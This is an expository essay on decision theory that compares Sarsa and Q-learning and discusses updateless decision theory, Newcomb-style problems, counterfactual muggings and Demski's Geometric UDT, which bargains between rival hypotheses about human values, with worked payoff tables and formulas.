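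The experiment compares two algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning. Both estimate Q-values, which here include all the reward still to come. After moving from state S to state S′ by action A and receiving reward R, each algorithm adjusts Q(S, A) towards a target:

- Sarsa: R + Q(S′, A′), where A′ is the action the agent actually takes next.
- Q-learning: R + max Q(S′, a), where the maximum is over every action a that the agent could take next.

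Sarsa's estimates therefore include the agent's future slips. A square beside the cliff gets a low value because the agent sometimes falls from it, so the agent learns a longer, safer route through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning estimates values as if the agent will act perfectly from the next step on. It correctly learns that the edge is the best route for an agent that never slips, but the agent using it still slips a tenth of the time, so it falls more often than the Sarsa agent and gets less reward per attempt.

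Sarsa works like an actualist, and Q-learning like a possibilist. Q-learning found the better route for an agent that will eventually stop experimenting, while Sarsa found the better one for an agent that won't. If the designer gradually reduces ε to zero, both algorithms end up with the shortest route. The comparison doesn't settle the moral dispute between actualists and possibilists.

A variant called Expected Sarsa replaces Q(S′, A′) with the average Q-value of the possible next actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one. This accounts for slips without waiting for them to happen. In tests over the first 100 attempts, Expected Sarsa did better than both other algorithms at every learning rate tested.

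### What an updateless agent adds

All of these problems also arise for agents that are not updateless. Anyone who buys a gym membership or agrees to a deadline has to consider what they will do later. There is no predictor, and the agent needs to think only about the future its present choice could lead to.

Updateless choice removes one reason an agent might fail to exploit an opportunity. Suppose a client pays 1 in advance, but only to people it correctly predicts will do the work, and the effort of working reduces the payoff by 0.2. Anyone without the job gets the safe 0.5. An agent that considers only what can still happen would skip the work if paid, so the client doesn't hire it and it gets 0.5. An updateless agent would do the work, for the same reason it pays the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker, so it is hired and gets 0.8. McClennen's resolute chooser can also keep to such a plan.

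Updatelessness doesn't help an agent that slips because of clumsiness or distraction. UDT1.1 makes a possibilist's assumption about such an agent unless the calculation of V includes the agent's errors. A walker who slips a tenth of the time should compare "aim along the edge" with "aim for the upper route", because "walk along the edge without slipping" is not a policy it can follow. UDT1.01 is closer to actualism because it starts from a guess at what the agent does elsewhere. Its recommendations are therefore sensible for an unreliable agent, but they can also leave the agent at "safe, unrehearsed".

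In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz defends the view that one should treat one's future acts like another agent's, and discusses a problem called Newcomb Insurance. There are two boxes, one of which is empty. The other is closed and contains $100 only if a highly reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take just that box. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the closed box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet on "accurate" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "inaccurate" wins $75 or loses $25.

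| Plan | Payoff if predicted to take one box | Payoff if predicted to take both | Payoff with a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 | $125 |
| one box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| both boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 | −$25 |

A causal reasoner choosing a whole plan holds the prediction fixed. "Both boxes, inaccurate" then beats "one box, accurate" in both columns, and "one box, inaccurate" beats "both boxes, accurate". Every good plan therefore seems to include a bet on "inaccurate". But when the agent actually bets, it is confident in the predictor and bets on "accurate". Schwarz accepts this mismatch because the agent controls only its present choice at each stage, so it has no reason to act differently now for the sake of a plan that would require changing both choices.

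For an updateless agent facing a perfect predictor, the mismatch disappears. If x is the probability of taking one box and y the probability of betting on "accurate",

V = −25 + 100x + 50y.

There is no cross term, so the agent should take one box whichever way it will bet, and bet on "accurate" regardless of how many boxes it took. A causal reasoner can't separate the choices like this, because it holds the prediction fixed, and each choice then affects how much the other is worth.

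In other cases, an updateless agent has more to keep track of than an ordinary one. Return to the safe option and the opportunity, where an agent that always plays safe has no reason to care how well it would have handled the opportunity. As an added illustration, suppose a patron who can predict the agent increases the safe reward by 0.2y, as a prize for competence. Then

V = (1 − x)(0.5 + 0.2y) + xy = 0.5 − 0.5x + 0.2y + 0.8xy.

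The agent should now take the opportunity only if y is above 0.625. The gain per unit increase in y is 0.2 + 0.8x, which is positive even when x is 0. Training that raises y from 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore worth 0.04 to an agent that always plays safe, even though that agent never uses the skill.

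## Bargaining between rival hypotheses about what to value

Planning is harder for an agent that doesn't know which results are good than for one that is unsure only of its own skill. Abram Demski discusses a machine with the harder problem in *Geometric UDT* (2025). The machine is far more intelligent than people, and its designers want it to produce whatever people value. They have narrowed this down to rainbows or puppies and think the two equally likely. Within three seconds of starting up, the machine will have seen enough of people to know which.

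Learning what people value seems to require updating, which an updateless agent never does. But it can still choose a policy that responds to evidence. Suppose that filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 in "rainbow world", where people value rainbows, and nothing in "puppy world". Filling it with puppies is worth 90 in puppy world, because puppies are harder to make, and nothing in rainbow world. Let x be the probability that the machine makes rainbows in rainbow world, and y the probability that it makes rainbows in puppy world. Then

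V = 0.5 × 100x + 0.5 × 90(1 − y) = 45 + 50x − 45y.

The best policy is to make whatever people turn out to value, for a value of 95.

Now suppose that whichever good people value, it counts equally in both worlds, including the one that isn't real. The value becomes

V = 0.5 × 100(x + y) + 0.5 × 90(2 − x − y) = 90 + 5x + 5y.

| In rainbow world | In puppy world | V if only the real world counts | V if both worlds count |
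|---|---|---|---|
| rainbows | puppies | 95 | 95 |
| rainbows | rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| puppies | puppies | 45 | 90 |
| puppies | rainbows | 0 | 95 |

The machine now always makes rainbows, even after learning that people value puppies. Making rainbows in puppy world loses 45 on average, because people there wanted puppies, but gains 50 because people might have valued rainbows and cared about puppy world too.

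As in the symmetric counterfactual mugging, each choice affects the other branch, but the choices are not entangled, because V has no cross term. Making rainbows in puppy world adds 5 to V whatever the machine would do in rainbow world. The result depends on how the two scales of value compare. If puppies were worth 110 instead of 90, the machine would always make puppies. That change would not alter the policy if only the real world counted.

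### Caring about other worlds

Demski calls hypotheses of the second kind "nosy neighbours", a name that Diffractor came up with. They are possible even if the value of a world depends only on what is in it, because a world can contain facts about other worlds. For example, somebody in puppy world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow world, and a person who values puppies might care about the puppies in the simulation. Demski argues that even the simulation may be unnecessary, because mathematics contains good approximate descriptions of both worlds. Someone who cares about patterns in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical system that produces complex shapes, already has values of this kind.

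A predictor can have the same effect even if nobody cares about other worlds for their own sake. If Omega, in puppy world, simulates rainbow world and creates or destroys real puppies depending on what the machine does in the simulation, then people who care only about real puppies have a reason to care what the machine would do in rainbow world.

The designers could give all such hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski rejects this because one of them may describe human values correctly. A commenter on the post objected to Demski's name for the alternative, "nice neighbours", because such neighbours wouldn't care if everyone around them was being tortured.

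### A product of gains

Demski instead treats the hypotheses as if they were people negotiating over the machine's policy. If they fail to agree, the machine falls back on the policy of an agent that does update. This baseline differs from the one in UDT1.01, which is a guess at the agent's own behaviour. Demski suggests two ways to construct the updating baseline when the evidence is inconclusive. The machine could maximise expected utility by its updated beliefs, or it could pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by updated probability, and act as if it were true. Either way, a hypothesis has more control over the baseline as it becomes more probable.

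The machine then compares whole policies, as UDT1.1 does. For each hypothesis H, it calculates how much better a policy would do than the baseline if H were true. It chooses the policy π that maximises the product of these gains:

∏ (E[U | H, π] − E[U | H, baseline]).

This is the Nash bargaining solution, which Demski says is mostly a habitual choice. It doesn't require a common scale for rainbows and puppies, because multiplying all the utilities under one hypothesis by ten multiplies every policy's product by ten and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

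In the example where both worlds count, the baseline is to make rainbows in rainbow world and puppies in puppy world. It is worth 100 if people value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. The gains are therefore 100(x + y − 1) and 90(1 − x − y), and their product is

−9,000(x + y − 1)².

Apart from its constants, this formula matches the one for the mother who wants to give her two children equal chances. The best x is 1 − y, and the best y is 1 − x. The machine may make some puppies in rainbow world only if it makes as many extra rainbows in puppy world. V has no cross term in this problem, so the entanglement comes entirely from multiplying the gains.

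Always making rainbows is no longer acceptable, since it gives a gain of 100 under one hypothesis and a loss of 90 under the other. But no acceptable policy improves on the baseline. Every policy with x + y = 1 has a product of zero, including the perverse one that makes puppies in rainbow world and rainbows in puppy world. Demski describes the hypotheses as trading some rainbows for some puppies, but with these numbers such a trade leaves both at the baseline.

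The chosen policy also maximises expected utility under some prior, though not necessarily the machine's own. Demski calls this a "fair" prior, in contrast with the "honest" one that reflects what the machine believes. Here the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19, or about 0.47. At that probability all policies are equally good, including always making rainbows, so the machine still needs the baseline to choose between them.

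### A swap that both hypotheses favour

The following variant is this report's, not Demski's. Suppose each good is worth 150 when the machine makes it in the other hypothesis's world. If people value rainbows, filling the puppy world with rainbows is worth 150, and filling the rainbow world with them is still worth 100. If people value puppies, filling the rainbow world with puppies is worth 150, and filling the puppy world with them is still worth 90.

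| In rainbow world | In puppy world | Gain if people value rainbows | Gain if people value puppies | Product | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rainbows | puppies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| puppies | rainbows | 50 | 60 | 3,000 | 150 |
| rainbows | rainbows | 150 | −90 | −13,500 | 125 |
| puppies | puppies | −100 | 150 | −15,000 | 120 |

The swap in the second row is best by either measure. V is 120 − 25x + 30y, so an ordinary updateless agent can decide on each half of the swap separately. Starting from the baseline, it gains 25 by changing only its choice in rainbow world and 30 by changing only its choice in puppy world. Under the product, however, either half alone is unacceptable because it leaves one hypothesis below its baseline, so the machine should make puppies in rainbow world only if it would also make rainbows in puppy world.

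The mutual dependence makes the baseline a trap for an agent that changes one choice at a time. Let s be the share of the first change that the machine makes, and t the share of the second. The product is

(150t − 100s)(150s − 90t) = 31,500st − 15,000s² − 13,500t².

Both slopes are zero at the baseline, and either change alone makes the product negative. Making both changes in equal shares raises the product from the first small step. The slopes are zero in any problem with at least two hypotheses, because all the gains are zero at the baseline, and a small change in one gain leaves the product at zero while the others stay at zero. A method that uses only slopes would therefore never leave the baseline, however good the available trades were.

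### Is it wrong to ignore the evidence?

One commenter thought that always making rainbows was the right answer in Demski's example. If neither hypothesis gives people a reason to care which world they are in, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows are easier to make. On this view, the conclusion seems wrong only because people don't think about their values this way. They want to follow a good process for working out what they value, and a well-designed machine would follow that process too.

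Demski replied that the answer depends on what the even odds mean. If people care about rainbows and puppies half and half, the machine should make rainbows. But if people have definite values that they don't yet know, the best outcome is for the machine to satisfy those values. The commenter answered that this distinction seems to disappear if both worlds are assumed to count equally. Demski partly conceded, agreeing that the case for tying the machine's values to people's real ones depends on people caring more about the world they are in.

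Demski's central argument was that people can know Geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever those are. This claim is too strong when the alternative is always making rainbows.

| Policy | Utility if people value rainbows | Utility if people value puppies |
|---|---|---|
| always rainbows | 200 | 0 |
| baseline, or any policy with x + y = 1 | 100 | 90 |

If people value rainbows, always making them is worth twice as much. Geometric UDT guarantees that the machine never does worse than an updating machine would, whichever hypothesis is true. In this example the guarantee reduces V by 5 units, but it prevents what Demski calls an avoidable catastrophe, in which people value puppies and never get any. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether one trusts the prior enough to gamble on it.

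Demski also mentions an infra-Bayesian defence, in which the machine assigns no probabilities to the hypotheses, which would lead to a slightly different policy. The best worst case is about 94.7, which the machine gets by setting x + y to 18/19. But if people value rainbows, that is less than the baseline's 100, so Geometric UDT would reject this policy.

Another commenter suggested that the designers ask the machine to make its output match the values it observes, rather than to make the whole collection of possible worlds good by those values. This fix would restore the first version of the problem. It works if people want a machine that serves them only in the world they are in, but it ignores any concern they have for other worlds.

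### Opposed hypotheses, weights and double losses

Demski points out a weakness in the method. Suppose the machine also considers the hypotheses that people want as many bells as possible and that they want as few as possible. Any policy that improves matters under one makes them worse under the other, so the gains under both must be zero. The product of all the gains is then zero, even for the swap that gains 50 and 60 under the other hypotheses. The machine becomes indifferent between that swap and the baseline, although the swap harms nobody.

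A commenter asked whether a single opposed pair is enough to cause the problem, and Demski confirmed that it is. Demski's original example contains such a pair when both worlds count equally, because the gains under the rainbow and puppy hypotheses then always have opposite signs and stay in the same proportion. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning, no policy can do better than another under one hypothesis without doing worse under a different one. Demski suggests requiring improvements only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, large enough that it very probably includes people's real values, but doesn't say how to choose one.

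The plain product also depends on how the designers divide up the prior. Suppose that, in the variant with the swap, they split the rainbow hypothesis into two identical halves, each with probability 1/4. The rainbow gain then enters the product twice, so the machine makes only 90 per cent of the change in rainbow world. This raises the rainbow gain from 50 to 60 and lowers the other hypothesis's gain from 60 to 45. *Geometric UDT* gives a second formula, which raises each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability. Under this formula, the two halves count together as one hypothesis with probability 1/2, and the machine makes the full swap again.

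With these powers, a given percentage change in a gain always matters in proportion to the hypothesis's probability. A commenter worried that they give more weight to less probable hypotheses when expected values are below 1. 0.5 raised to a small power is indeed larger than 0.5 raised to a large one, but measuring utility in smaller units would make every gain larger than 1 without changing the order of the policies, so the worry is unfounded.

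The same commenter also correctly pointed out that two losses multiply to a positive number, so the product can favour a policy that is bad under every hypothesis. In the variant, a machine that made nothing in either world would lose 100 under one hypothesis and 90 under the other, giving a product of 9,000, three times the score of the swap. The machine therefore has to exclude every policy that falls below the baseline under any hypothesis before it compares products, as Nash's solution normally requires.

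### Revising the prior

Geometric UDT is an attempt to make precise an older idea, open-minded updatelessness. According to LessWrong's entry on *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, the aim is to allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) introduced the idea in *Open-minded updatelessness* for agents that fail to think of a relevant possibility when they choose a policy.

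Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice faces a predictor who moves first and foresees her policy. She gets −10 in a crash, −1 if she swerves after the predictor keeps going, and 0 if the predictor swerves and she doesn't. She adopts a policy of never swerving because she expects the predictor to foresee it and swerve. But the predictor keeps going, and it occurs to her only then that it might be "crazy", meaning that it keeps going whatever she does.

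A closed-minded Alice sticks to her policy, while an open-minded Alice asks what policy she should have chosen at the start, had she thought of crazy predictors. If she would have given them probability c, never swerving has an expected utility of −10c and swerving has an expected utility of −1, so she should swerve if c is above 1/10. She doesn't update c after seeing the predictor keep going, because c is a prior probability.

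An ordinary predictor can exploit this by deliberately not swerving, so that Alice thinks of crazy predictors and swerves. She then gets −1 against a predictor who would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues do not prove that there is a way out of this conflict, and they argue that Alice should accept it. If c is 1/2, for example, a policy that nobody can exploit is worth −5 under her revised prior, compared with −1 for swerving.

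Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) extends the idea to agents that have thought of every possibility but may have given some of them the wrong weight. Suppose an agent's prior gives probability 1/2 to a world run by lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. The agent then refuses a counterfactual mugging on Earth, even when it knows it is on Earth. The lizards act like No-mega, who rewards people who would have refused Omega. Demski worries that an agent needs a broad prior to learn, and that a broad prior will contain many such worlds. One remedy in the essay is for the agent to update on each fact after a delay. Demski doesn't firmly endorse this remedy, and an imaginary critic in the essay objects that it makes the agent dynamically inconsistent.

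The essay also contains an early sketch of the bargaining idea. Omega visits five times but tosses its coin only once. On tails, it asks for $100 at each visit. On heads, it pays $10,000 for each time the agent would have paid on tails. The agent starts with $500, so if it pays n times, it ends with 500 + 10,000n dollars on heads and 500 − 100n dollars on tails. An agent that maximises expected money pays all five times, because each payment is worth making whatever it does on the other visits. An agent that maximises the product of the two final sums pays only twice, because the product is 20,500 × 300 = 6.15 million at n = 2 and 6.1 million at n = 3. Under this second rule, whether to pay on one visit depends on how often the agent pays on the others.

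### Which facts the hypotheses should divide

That sketch uses a fallback of $0 in both branches. Under the later proposal's baseline, an updating agent refuses every request and keeps its $500 either way. Any payment would leave the tails branch below that baseline, so the agent never pays. Demski had already noticed that the branch that pays gets nothing in return and so has no reason to bargain.

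This result assumes that heads and tails are separate hypotheses. In the small counterfactual mugging, an agent that puts both outcomes in one hypothesis has a gain of 45x and pays. If it separates them, the gains are 100x on heads and −10x on tails, and it refuses. A commenter on the 2024 essay proposed that an agent should keep its prior about physics but learn about logic. This would be one way to decide which facts to separate.

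In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski proposes separating possible worlds into hypotheses according to what the agent is morally uncertain about. If the agent has no moral uncertainty, all worlds belong to one hypothesis and it follows ordinary UDT. If every fact bears on what the agent should care about, Demski suggests that it should behave like an agent that updates on everything. An agent between these extremes may still refuse Omega if it cares only about the real world and treats the result of the toss as part of its moral uncertainty. Demski says that the details are unsettled.

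The symmetric mugging, with its $10 request and $100 prize on each side of the coin, raises a difficulty for the second extreme. An agent that updates on the toss and treats its two choices as separate refuses both times and gets nothing. Let x and y again be the probabilities of paying on tails and on heads. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the product of the gains is

(100x − 10y)(100y − 10x),

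which is highest when the agent always pays and gains $90 on either side. Paying on one side alone leaves that side $10 below its baseline. So even an agent that separates every fact shouldn't always act like one that updates, because both branches can gain from a joint change that neither would make alone.
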